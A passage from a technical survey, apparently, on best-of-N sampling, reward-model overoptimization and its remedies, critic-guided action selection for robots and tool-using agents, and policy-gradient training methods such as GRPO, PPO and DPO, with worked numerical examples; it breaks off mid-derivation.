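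The error term is √(N ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's ordinary responses. Best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it is under the policy. If the reward model's big errors are on exactly the responses that win, selection can multiply the mean squared error by as much as N. Taking the square root puts the result back in units of reward. In the worthless-tail example, ε² is about 0.01 because 1% of responses have an error of nearly 1, so the error term is 0.32 at N = 10 and 0.8 at N = 64. The defect actually reduces reward by about 0.10 and 0.47, so the bound is loose here, but it rises with N as the actual loss does.

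With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the two terms sum to 0.53 at N = 10, 0.15 at N = 100 and 0.32 at N = 1,000. The best N is about 100, but a developer would need to know C and ε to find it, and both can vary by prompt.

Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the regret of best-of-N grows like √(N ε²), so a tighter proof could not remove this growth from the worst-case bound. Even with the ideal N, worst-case regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), compared with ε for the best possible method. Making the reward model eight times as accurate would therefore cut best-of-N's worst-case regret to a quarter, and the best method's to an eighth. But when answers are simply right or wrong, as in most mathematics benchmarks, a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

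Aminian and colleagues derived a different bound, which stays finite however large N gets. But this bound depends on the reward model's largest error on any possible response, not its average error, and ordinary test sets don't measure that largest error.

### Selecting less greedily

In best-of-N, N sets both the amount of computation and how strongly selection favors high scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a selection method called InferenceTimePessimism, which has a second parameter, β, that controls how cautious the selection is.

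1. Sample N candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate the weight max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β), with the threshold λ chosen so that the weights average exactly 1.
3. Calculate M = (R_max − λ)/β, where R_max is the highest score the reward model can give. M is the largest weight any response could have.
4. Go through a fresh batch of N candidates in the order the policy produced them. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by M, and return the first one accepted.
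5. If none gets through, return one more ordinary sample.

The four lease answers from earlier scored 0.4, 1.9, 0.9 and −0.6. With β = 0.5, the amounts by which scores exceed λ must add up to 4 × 0.5 = 2. This gives λ = 0.4, with the top answer 1.5 above it and the runner-up 0.5 above. Their weights are 3 and 1, and the other two answers get 0. If the highest possible score is 2.4, then M = 4, and the program accepts answers like the top one 75% of the time and answers like the runner-up 25% of the time. A larger β makes the program more cautious. With β = 2, λ drops to −1.35 and all four answers get some weight, in the proportions 41%, 28%, 22% and 9% from highest score to lowest.

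No response can become more than M times as likely as it was under the policy, and M does not keep growing with N. Extra candidates only help the program estimate λ and find a response it can accept. With the right β, the regret is of order √(C ε²), which is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee. But the right β is about ε/√C, so it again depends on C and ε, which the developer doesn't know.

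Huang and colleagues tested the cautious method on GSM8K, with Phi-3-Mini as the policy and 8,192 candidates per question. With OASST, a weak reward model, best-of-N scored 5.6% below the policy's own accuracy. The cautious method scored 0.9% above it, with a margin of error of about the same size, so it prevented the harm but gained almost nothing. With two stronger reward models, both methods gained between 12% and 13.1%, and best-of-N was slightly ahead. The comparison somewhat favors the cautious method, because the researchers reported it at its best β while best-of-N had to use all 8,192 candidates.

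Sriraman and Block make a similar criticism, although Block also worked on the earlier paper. They note that in those experiments best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly got better results or needed fewer samples. Their simpler fix is to sample N candidates, keep the top N/M, and return one of those at random, where M is a number the developer chooses. If M is 10, the program picks from the top 10 of 100 candidates, or the top 100 of 1,000. In their bound on win rate, the error term is M times the share of pairs that the reward model orders wrongly, and it does not grow with N.

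The worthless-tail example allows a rough comparison of these rules. The table assumes that each response's score equals its quantile and that the program may draw up to 256 candidates.

| Rule | Setting | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 256 | 0.08 |
| Best-of-N with a cap | N = 9 | 0.81 |
| Soft best-of-N | temperature 0.1 | 0.81 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Random pick from the top tenth | M = 10 | 0.85 |

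All four remedies prevent the collapse, and they differ far less from each other than from plain best-of-256. The cap also needs far less compute than the others because it generates 9 candidates instead of 256. But these settings suit a defect in the top 1%. If the top 10% were worthless, picking from the top tenth would return a worthless response nearly every time.

Soft selection can work less well in practice than in this calculation. For robot policies, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only a modest benefit from it at N = 75. No single temperature gave both the most safely completed tasks and the fewest episodes with a safety violation under every type of scoring error.

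Yu and colleagues object that InferenceTimePessimism holds back all unusual responses equally, including unusually good ones. They instead lower the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses from the policy. When its prediction error on a response is large, the response is probably unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the error. This method requires access to the reward model's activations, but it doesn't require correct answers.

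On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the penalty still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, while ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking response gave 22.1% with 512 candidates. Using the reward model on that task seems to have been worse than ignoring it when there were many candidates, and the penalty only partly made up for that. A penalty on unfamiliarity also can't catch a wrong response that looks ordinary.

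### Finding the peak with known true rewards

If a developer can obtain true rewards for a sample of responses, the peak of V(N) is easy to locate. Khalaf and colleagues automate this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It converts proxy scores to quantiles, estimates the true reward at each quantile, and solves for the setting at which more selection stops helping. For best-of-N that means finding the n at which

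∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0,

where the left-hand side is the slope of V. In the worthless-tail example the solution is n ≈ 9.49, which rounds to 9. The same approach can set the temperature in soft best-of-N. The true rewards might come from a stronger and more expensive model, since the developer needs them only once.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. Because μ need not be a whole number, it gives finer control than N. If scores are uniformly distributed, the method's KL divergence is at most 0.007 above the minimum possible for the same average proxy reward. But Best-of-Poisson still returns the top-scored candidate, so with a large μ the true reward collapses as it does for best-of-N. Setting μ therefore requires HedgeTune or a similar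 method.

In one experiment, a proxy was deliberately made wrong for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N at the tuned temperature beat plain best-of-N by at least 10%. Another experiment used small reward models trained on the preferences of a much larger one, which stood in for the true reward. Where this reward peaked, tuning recovered the peak. Where a proxy disagreed with the larger model throughout, the best setting was not to rank at all. HedgeTune can find the best use of a bad signal but can't improve the signal, and a single setting may suit some prompts and not others.

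It also relies on V(N) having only one turning point. Gui and colleagues correctly state that V(N) turns no more often than Q does. Khalaf and colleagues state that V(N) has only one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but this fails if, for example, the true reward equals u up to the 90th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. V(N) then rises to 0.49 at N = 3, drops to 0.04 at N = 30 and passes 0.99 by N = 50,000, so solving for a flat point could return the bottom of the dip.

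### Ensembles and score tails

Without true rewards, a developer can look for disagreement among several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

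Suppose one answer gets a score of 2 from all five models, and another gets 1 from four of them and 7 from the fifth. Averaging ranks the second answer higher, by 2.2 to 2. Using the lowest score ranks the first answer higher, by 2 to 1, and so does subtracting half the variance from the average, by 2 to −0.68. A single model's mistake can therefore decide the result under averaging, but not under the two conservative rules.

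Coste and colleagues ranked up to 12,500 responses per prompt, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Averaging still led to overoptimization with these noisy labels, but the two conservative rules did not. All three ended up to about 75% better than a single model. Ensembles need no true rewards, but scoring takes five times as much computation. They also can't correct an error that every member shares. If the people who supplied the comparisons favored long answers too much, all five models will probably agree in scoring long answers too high.

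Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to decide separately for each prompt how cautious to be. Their method rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and looks at roughly the top √N of them. From these it computes a number κ, known as the Hill estimate, which is large when the leading scores crowd up against the maximum of 1. It then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts. With α near 1, the program weights candidates exponentially by score, as soft best-of-N does. With α near 2, the weights are linear in the score, which is close to InferenceTimePessimism. A prompt with a typical κ gets 1.5.

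Hsu and colleagues tested this method on mathematics, multiple-choice and chat tasks with up to 1,024 candidates. They report that its performance peaked higher than the cautious method's and avoided the decline that best-of-N showed as the number of candidates grew. They acknowledge that κ is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and that their formula for α is a rule of thumb.

A more basic problem is that κ describes the proxy scores, not their errors. In the worthless-tail example, a perfect reward model and the defective one can give the same set of scores, so Best-of-Tails would treat them the same. Gui and colleagues couldn't run Best-of-Tails on their public pools, which lacked the information needed to rescale the scores. They did test whether a cruder measure that also uses only scores, the spread among the highest ones, predicted where a cap on N would help. Its AUC was 0.355, worse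 than guessing. Their check on the top four responses, which uses known correctness, had an AUC of 0.983.

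## Ranking single steps in software agents and robots

When a robot chooses one of four possible arm movements, the choice determines what its camera shows next and which movements are still possible, whereas a chatbot's choice among four answers has no effect on the next user's question. If the gripper releases a mushroom too early, the robot has to pick it up again, and if the mushroom has rolled off the table, no later choice will fix the mistake. Software agents have the same problem with deleted files and sent emails. Because a robot or agent can carry out only one of the candidates, the score has to predict the outcome of each.

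Small differences in the success rate of each step become large differences over a long task. Suppose a robot's task takes 50 steps, each step goes right 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The robot then completes the task 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 97% only 22%. Ranking can therefore do a lot of good or harm even if it changes the quality of each choice only slightly.

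### Critics as rankers

A critic, which estimates the reward still to come after an action, can provide such a score. For an action a in a situation s, its target is

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over everything that might happen next under a given policy.

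Ranking with a critic applies best-of-N sampling at every step. The program samples N actions from the frozen policy, executes the one with the highest Q(s, a), observes the new state and repeats.

Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) introduced this method for general-purpose policies on real robots in *Steering Your Generalists*, and called it V-GPS. They trained one critic on about 175,000 recorded demonstrations from two kinds of robot. The recordings contained no rewards, so they gave the last three steps of each demonstration a reward of 0 and every earlier step −1. Q then measures roughly how soon the task will be finished. With γ = 0.98, for example, an action that leads to 10 penalized steps has a value of −9.1, and one that leads to 20 has −16.6.

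A critic trained only on demonstrations is trained on few bad actions, so it may badly overrate an unusual one. To reduce this risk, Nakamoto and colleagues used Cal-QL, a training method that lowers the scores of actions missing from the data. They also allowed the action to be sampled with the same exponential weighting as soft best-of-N, instead of always taking the one with the highest score.

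V-GPS was tested on a real robot arm with Octo-small-1.5, a small open policy that often gripped objects badly, dropped them early or held on to them too long.

| Task | Octo alone | Octo with V-GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Green pepper in pot | 15% | 35% |
| Sweet potato on cloth | 30% | 35% |
| Mushroom on cloth | 35% | 70% |
| Mushroom in pot | 30% | 55% |
| Sushi in pot | 10% | 30% |
| Spoon in pot | 25% | 40% |
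| Average | 24% | 44% |

All of these rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per task. If so, the improvement with the sweet potato amounts to one extra success, but the improvement across all six tasks is much harder to attribute to chance.

In simulation, the same critic raised the average success rate of all five policies tested, though by very different amounts. Octo-small-1.5 went from 2% to 18%, Octo-small from 27% to 34%, and Octo-base only from 17% to 18%. The largest gains came from moving an eggplant over a wall into a basket, where Octo-small improved from 49% to 84%. Ranking lowered success on some tasks, such as putting a spoon on a towel, where Octo-small fell from 52% to 46%.

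V-GPS needs a policy that produces different actions when sampled repeatedly. Its extra computation could be a problem for robots that must react very quickly. Nakamoto and colleagues also expect the method to be of limited use with unfamiliar objects and instructions, because the critic's training data came from only two kinds of robot.

### How accurate the critic has to be

Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) derived a condition under which choosing by critic is sure to help. Let b be an ordinary sample from the policy, and let G be the amount by which the best candidate's true long-term value exceeds that of b. The critic's error on a candidate is its score minus the true value. Let ε be the difference between the largest and smallest error in the candidate set. Then

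true value of the chosen action − true value of b ≥ G − ε.

Selection improves on an ordinary sample whenever G is larger than ε. Suppose b is worth 0.50 and the best candidate is worth 0.70, so G = 0.20. If the critic overrates every candidate by 0.30, the ranking is still correct and ε is 0. If its errors range from −0.05 to 0.10, ε is 0.15 and the chosen action is better than b by at least 0.05. If ε is 0.25, improvement is no longer guaranteed, although selection may still help.

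A critic can have a large ε even if it fits its training data perfectly. Its estimates may predict what happens when the human operators who recorded the data continue after the action, but in use the frozen policy continues instead. This difference affects the ranking only if the operators' advantage over the policy varies between candidates.

Yao and colleagues also show that if each choice of a single action improves the expected return by g on average, the improvement for the whole task is g/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an average gain or loss of 0.01 per choice becomes a gain or loss of 1 over the whole task. The average is over the situations the robot reaches when it uses the critic, and these may differ from the situations in the training data.

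The ABI critic scores a chunk of several consecutive actions. It trains on recordings without rewards to learn which situations tend to follow a chunk, and the user supplies the reward for a particular task later. All tests were in simulation. On OGBench, a set of navigation and manipulation tasks, a weak imitation policy succeeded 3.0% of the time by itself and 38.6% when the ABI critic ranked 16 candidates before every action. Two other critics, ranking candidates from the same frozen policy, reached 16.7% and 12.8%.

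To measure the practical counterpart of G − ε more directly, the researchers also ran all eight candidate chunks in 48 situations with a simulated walking robot and recorded each chunk's reward. ABI's choices captured 87% of the gain available over a random pick, compared with 32% for those of a critic called TD-JEPA.

Ranking candidates at each step can achieve results that ranking whole attempts can't. In one maze, the policy reached the goal in 0.3% of attempts. Choosing among 16 whole attempts with a perfect checker would raise that to about 5%, but ranking 16 candidates at every step raised it to 46.3%. The policy evidently produced useful movements often but rarely strung enough of them together. Ranking is still limited to the actions the policy proposes, and on a task that involved moving two cubes, success was 0% with and without ranking.

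### Acceptance margins

If two candidates' scores differ by more than ε, the higher-scoring one is actually better. As a safeguard, the robot can therefore execute the policy's own action b unless the best alternative outscores it by more than a margin δ. If δ is at least ε, a replacement is never worse than b. However, the robot also passes up real improvements smaller than δ. Developers don't know ε, so they have to tune δ.

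Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynin-Robotics*, use such a margin in a robot policy that can predict images as well as actions. Their score is a prediction about images instead of a Q-value. The procedure is:

1. Generate a chunk of actions in the normal way.
2. Create alternatives by replacing the parts of the chunk that had low probability with other likely options.
3. For each version, compute how probable a fixed reference image is as the result of those actions.
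4. Rank the versions by this probability, with a penalty for actions that the policy rarely produces.
5. Execute the top alternative only if it makes the reference image more probable by at least δ, measured in average log-probability, and also has a better combined score than the original. Otherwise execute the original.

The benefit was small. On two simulated tasks, selecting fruit and inserting a flower, success rose from 45.8% to 46.3% with familiar instructions and from 41.4% to 42.0% with reworded ones. The number of actions generated per second fell by almost half. One possible reason for the small gain is that the reference image was the model's prediction of what would follow the policy's own action, which makes it hard for an alternative action to do better.

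Success rose to 48.9% and 47.7% when the reference was a predicted image of the finished task. But Lee and colleagues got similar results, 49.6% and 47.3%, without any ranking, by giving the model the goal image and having it generate the actions together with a prediction of the next image. This method was nearly as fast as the plain policy. They didn't compare filtering with and without the margin, so the margin's contribution is unknown.

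### Steering an action while the policy generates it

Many recent robot policies are flow policies, which turn random noise into an action over several small steps. The program can therefore use the critic before the action is finished. The critic's gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise Q fastest, and the program can push each step a little in that direction. The policy's weights stay frozen, as in ranking, but the program needs only one candidate.

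The difficulty is that a critic learns from finished actions, and its gradient on half-formed noise can be meaningless. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a method called QGF. If a_t is the unfinished action at time t, which runs from 0 to 1, and v is the direction in which the policy is moving it, QGF estimates the finished action as

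â = a_t + (1 − t)v.

It computes the critic's gradient at â and moves a_t in the direction v + (1/β)∇Q(s, â). A smaller β gives the critic more influence.

On simulated manipulation tasks from OGBench, QGF did better than best-of-4 and nearly as well as best-of-16, with far less computation than either. QGF combined with best-of-4 matched best-of-16. QGF also did slightly better than the best of five methods that used the same critic to train the policy.

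Steering can push an action outside what the policy would normally do, where the critic is least reliable. Zhou and colleagues saw this with an older variant that takes the gradient at the noisy action. Its actions got higher critic scores than those from best-of-N, but they were the least like the training data, and the variant performed poorly. Steering too strongly also hurt QGF itself. Cutting the critic's training data to a quarter made QGF worse on some tasks, but doing the same to the policy's data made little difference.

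Yao and colleagues compared steering and ranking with their own critic and found that the better method depended on the data. After training on recordings of broad exploration, steering averaged a return of 630, compared with 573 for best-of-16 ranking. On OGBench, where their recordings covered a narrower range of behavior, steering succeeded 23.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for best-of-16. Steering may have worked better for Zhou and colleagues because they used OGBench datasets with at least 100 million recorded steps.

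*VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) found that the usual gradient estimates are least accurate early in generation, when the noise could still turn into many different actions. Kim's method estimates the gradient at a slightly later, less noisy point and carries it back to the current one. A fast version of the method had the highest success rates of the methods compared on two robot benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa.

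### Guided Action Flow on a real robot

In *Guided Action Flow*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested steering on a physical robot. They fine-tuned and then froze SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. For each task, they recorded 40 attempts by the frozen policy, including failures, and trained a 2.7-million-parameter critic on the outcomes.

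Across six tasks, with 40 attempts per task for each method, the success rate rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The improvement ranged from 15 percentage points for putting a bottle in a box to 35 for taking a red parcel out of a box. The success rate also rose in tests with changed lighting or an added distracting object, from 34.2% to 49.2%.

They also replaced the critic's gradient with random pushes of the same size. On three tasks, the real gradient raised success by 25 points and the random pushes lowered it by 13. The real gradient typically moved the action by only 3% to 5% of the distance between two ordinary samples from the policy. The large effect of such small changes is consistent with slight imprecision at each step adding up over a long task.

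On two tasks, a critic with incomplete information was worse than no critic. The full critic raised success by 20 points, but one without the camera images lowered it by 21 points, and one without the robot's joint positions and gripper state lowered it by 17.5. Success fell even though the policy itself still had all of this information.

Yang and colleagues measured how well the critic's scores separated successful attempts from failed ones, and found an AUC of 0.66 at the start of an attempt and 0.997 at the end. The second figure is less impressive because the camera images near the end may show whether the bottle is in the box. Choosing or steering an action requires comparing different actions in the same situation, and this test doesn't isolate that ability.

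### When extra computation is worth spending

In a video game or a sandbox (an isolated copy of a computer system), an operator can save the current state, try several continuations and keep one of them. Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) studied this procedure in *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*. At certain points in an episode, their program runs the frozen policy forward seven times, usually for 20 steps each. It scores the continuations and resumes from the end of the best one.

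On the medium difficulty of Craftax, a survival game, the average return rose 12.8%, from 32.1 to 36.2. Picking one of the seven continuations at random gave 32.0. The improvement came mainly from differences in random events rather than better decisions. In 85% of cases, all seven continuations began with the same action. When all seven had the same random events, the differences between them shrank by 69% and the average return was 31.5, no better than the original 32.1.

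Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping runs in which the game's random events turned out well. A physical robot can't do this, because nobody can rewind the world and keep the attempt in which a pepper happened not to slip. A program that kept only the best first action, as a robot would have to, would capture about 11% of the gain available within the 20 steps. Keeping lucky runs could also let a developer report a higher score for a policy that hasn't become better at choosing actions.

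Admoni and colleagues also asked when branching is worthwhile. They measure the potential gain at a given point by the dispersion, which is the highest return among the continuations minus the average. If three continuations earn 2, 3 and 10, the average is 5 and the dispersion is 5. Even a perfect scorer can't gain more than this within the 20 steps. The average dispersion was below 0.1 in the easy and hard versions of Craftax, compared with 0.46 in the medium version. Branching had no clear effect in the easy version and lowered the return by 3.9% in the hard one.

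Because the dispersion is known only after the continuations have run, the researchers trained a simple linear model to predict it from the current observation. Branching only where the model predicted high dispersion kept 69% of the improvement with 48% of the branching. In another game, Asterix, the opportunities were spread more evenly, and branching at regular intervals worked better.

Better scoring added little by comparison. The agent's own value function gave a return of 36.2, GPT-4o reading descriptions of the continuations gave 35.8, and choosing the continuation with the most points gave 35.4. Five methods of making the candidates more varied all gave lower returns than ordinary samples from the policy, since an unusual action can be poor or lead to a state that the policy handles badly.

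A higher average can also come with more catastrophic episodes. In an exploratory comparison, their share rose from 3.0% to 6.1% with branching. The groups of episodes differed in other ways, so branching may not be the cause, but such an increase is worth checking for where failures would do serious harm.

### Choosing the right tool call

A software agent can try alternative actions in a sandbox, but it can't take back an email or a payment. For such actions, a scorer has to evaluate the tool call (a command to another program) before it runs. Developers often use step-level scorers for this.

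*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably these scorers pick the right call. Each of its 984 test cases contains the history of a task, descriptions of the available tools, one correct action and one plausible but wrong action. Some of the wrong actions are a model's mistaken answers when asked for the next step of a correct solution. Others come from complete failed attempts, in which a language model located the first mistake and proposed a correction. Three language models then checked the pairs, and their verdicts agreed with human judgment in 96 of 100 sampled cases.

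A step that appears to make progress can be wrong. In one case, a user asks an agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The wrong action immediately calls the copy command with full file paths, which fails because this version of the command accepts only names in the current folder. The correct action is to change folders first, even though that step copies nothing.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a scorer picked the correct action. Guessing would score 50%. The tasks come from four existing benchmarks, GTA, ToolTalk, BFCL and ToolSandbox.

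| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM-GRPO (trained for tool use) | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (trained for mathematics) | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |

Scorers trained for mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49% and 53%, so their skill didn't carry over to tool use. The specialized scorer came first, but Li and colleagues had trained it on other cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox. On the two benchmarks outside its training data, Claude-4.5-haiku and GPT-5 both beat it. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the low scores on BFCL show that a model that is right about 90% of the time on one set of tools can be worse than guessing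 on another.

Li and colleagues then used various scorers to guide best-of-8 search on GTA and BFCL. Scorers that were more accurate on the test cases improved the agent more, and those below 50% accuracy often made it perform worse than it did without ranking.

A rough calculation shows how these accuracies affect a whole task. If an agent gets each tool call right 80% of the time and a task needs ten correct calls in a row, the agent succeeds 11% of the time without ranking. With ranking, the agent drafts two independent calls at each step and a scorer chooses one. A scorer that is right in 75% of the cases where exactly one draft is correct raises the success rate to 88% per step and 28% for the task. A scorer that is right in 45% of those cases lowers the task's success rate to 9%. A perfect scorer would raise it to 66%, and the remaining failures would come from steps where both drafts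 were wrong.

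## Turning scores into a change of the policy

A developer who ranks candidates has to sample and score several actions for every query. Training on the scores moves this work to the start, and afterwards the policy needs only one sample to produce a good action. To train on the scores, the developer has to convert them into a direction in which to change the policy's weights. The policy gradient is the most common way to do this, and it is easiest to understand in a policy with only three possible actions.

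### The slope for each action

Give each action i an adjustable number θ_i, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

π_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j).

If action j earns reward r_j, the policy's average reward is r̄ = Σ_j π_j r_j. Raising θ_i slightly raises π_i at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers every other π_j at the rate π_i π_j. The average reward therefore changes at the rate

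π_i r_i − π_i Σ_j π_j r_j = π_i (r_i − r̄).

An action becomes more probable if its reward is above the policy's current average. The table applies the formula to three actions with an average reward of 0.35. A step of size 1 adds each action's slope to its logit.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Slope | −0.175 | 0.045 | 0.130 |
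| Probability after one step | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Probability that best-of-4 picks it | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The step raises the average reward from 0.35 to 0.40. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.76 immediately but leaves the policy's probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It takes eight gradient steps of this size to raise action 3's probability above 59%, the rate at which best-of-4 selects it. From then on, the policy reaches that rate with a single draw. Action 2's probability rises for the first three steps and then falls, because the average reward has passed action 2's reward of 0.5.

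The size of the rewards matters here, whereas best-of-N uses only their order. If action 2 earned 0.9 instead of 0.5, best-of-4 would still pick action 3 in 59% of cases. But the slopes would be 0.129 for action 2 and 0.106 for action 3, so the first step would favor action 2, the second-best action. Rewards that are close together also make all the slopes small, which slows training.

Because of the factor π_i, the update also depends on coverage. An action with a reward of 1 but a probability of 0.001 would have a slope of only about 0.00065, and an action the policy never samples can't gain from its own score.

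### Estimating the gradient from samples

A language model has no separate logit for each possible response. Its weights affect all responses at once, and nobody can sum over every response. Lambert's textbook derives the general form using the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights:

∇ (average reward) = average over sampled responses y of r(y) ∇log π(y).

The developer samples responses, scores them, and changes the weights to raise the log-probability of each response in proportion to its score. The gradient estimate, averaged over the samples, approaches the true gradient when there are enough of them but can be very noisy when there are few.

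Subtracting a baseline from every reward reduces the noise in the gradient estimate and leaves the average gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response. In the three-action example, subtracting the average reward of 0.35 cuts the variance of a one-sample estimate from 0.20 to 0.06. If every reward were 10 points higher, the variance would be 68 without a baseline and still 0.06 with the new average subtracted. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and the main algorithms differ largely in how they estimate it.

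REINFORCE, the oldest of them, can use a baseline such as a running average of rewards. RLOO samples several responses to each prompt, and each response's baseline is the average score of the others. In the lease example, the top answer scored 1.9 and the other three averaged 0.23, so its advantage is 1.67. Scores from reward models trained on comparisons may also be shifted by a different constant for each prompt, and subtracting a baseline from the same prompt cancels that constant.

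GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The lease scores of 0.4, 1.9, 0.9 and −0.6 become advantages of −0.28, 1.39, 0.28 and −1.39. The division has a large effect when a checker returns only 1 or 0. If four of eight attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −1. If only one passes, it gets 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the scores for that prompt do not change the policy.

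Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. Some developers avoid this bias by dropping the division, which makes GRPO's advantage the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor. Lambert points out that dropping it has a drawback, because the policy may be able to learn most from a problem it solved only once.

PPO trains a critic to predict the final reward at every token, so different parts of a response can have different advantages. RLOO and the usual form of GRPO give every token of a response the same advantage, including tokens in a mistaken sentence of an otherwise good answer. But they avoid training and storing a critic, which is usually another network about as large as the language model itself.

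### Limiting each step and the total distance

Generating responses is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that produced the samples. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ = π_new(y)/π_old(y), where π_old is the policy that generated the batch, and maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where A is the advantage and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. GRPO uses the same formula.

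Suppose ε is 0.2 and the batch contains action 3, which has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.20. Once its probability passes 0.24, the expression stops rising and that sample no longer affects the weights. If other samples have pushed the probability down to 0.15, raising it still increases the expression, because taking the minimum removes only the incentive to go too far in the intended direction. In a language model, the limit applies to each token, which can slow the learning of rare but important tokens, since a token with a probability of 1% reaches its limit at 1.2%.

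Clipping restricts the change from one batch, but the next batch starts from the new policy, so hundreds of small steps can still take the policy a long way. The KL penalty limits the total distance from the policy before training, π_ref. When the reward includes a penalty of weight β, the best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Soft best-of-N approximates this same policy, with its temperature λ in the place of β. Without a penalty, training in the three-action example would move towards choosing action 3 every time. With β = 1, the best policy chooses the three actions 33%, 32% and 35% of the time. With β = 0.5, action 3 reaches 53%, and with β = 0.1, 99%.

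Lambert reports that many developers who train reasoning models on automatically checkable answers now omit the penalty. With a learned reward model, omitting it lets training move the policy further from the responses on which the scores are most reliable.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

Developers can also change the policy without computing advantages by fine-tuning it on its highest-ranked responses as if people had written them. This is the form of rejection sampling that changes weights. Lambert gives typical settings of 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt and a sampling temperature between 0.7 and 1.0.

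The developer has to decide whether to keep the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses overall. Suppose the best responses to five prompts score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the runner-up on the third prompt scores 0.7. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives one example per prompt, while keeping the top five overall gives two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth. Selecting overall may therefore drop the prompt on which the policy most needs improvement, and it assumes that scores from different prompts are comparable.

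Fine-tuning a policy on the highest-scoring responses can improve it even if the reward model is useless, for example by making the policy's format more consistent. Lambert therefore suggests training a second copy of the policy on randomly chosen responses to the same prompts. If the copy trained on the highest-scoring responses isn't better than the one trained on random responses, either the reward model or the set of samples isn't providing a useful signal.

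Keeping one winner per prompt trains the policy to imitate its own best-of-N output, which is called best-of-N distillation. If the imitation were perfect, distilling best-of-4 in the three-action example would change the policy's probabilities to 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59, and each later query would need one sample instead of four. In practice, the imitation is less exact, especially on prompts unlike the training prompts.

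A developer can also use every candidate instead of discarding most of them. The developer estimates each candidate's score quantile u from its rank and weights the candidate by N u^(N−1), so candidates that are more likely to win count for more. For N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile gets a weight of 2.9 and one at the median gets 0.5.

Repeating the procedure raises the effective N quickly. The best of 4 samples from a policy that already imitates best-of-4 has the same distribution as the best of 16 from the original, and a third round brings it to 64. In the earlier example where the top 1% of scores belong to worthless responses, three rounds of perfect imitation would leave a policy that gives worthless answers 47% of the time, even though the developer never ranked more than four candidates at once.

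### Training on pairs of ranked candidates

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both winning and losing candidates, whereas fine-tuning on winners ignores the losing ones. The developer ranks several candidates and keeps a pair, usually a high-scoring response as the chosen one, y_c, and a lower-scoring response as the rejected one, y_r.

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

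r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy's own probabilities:

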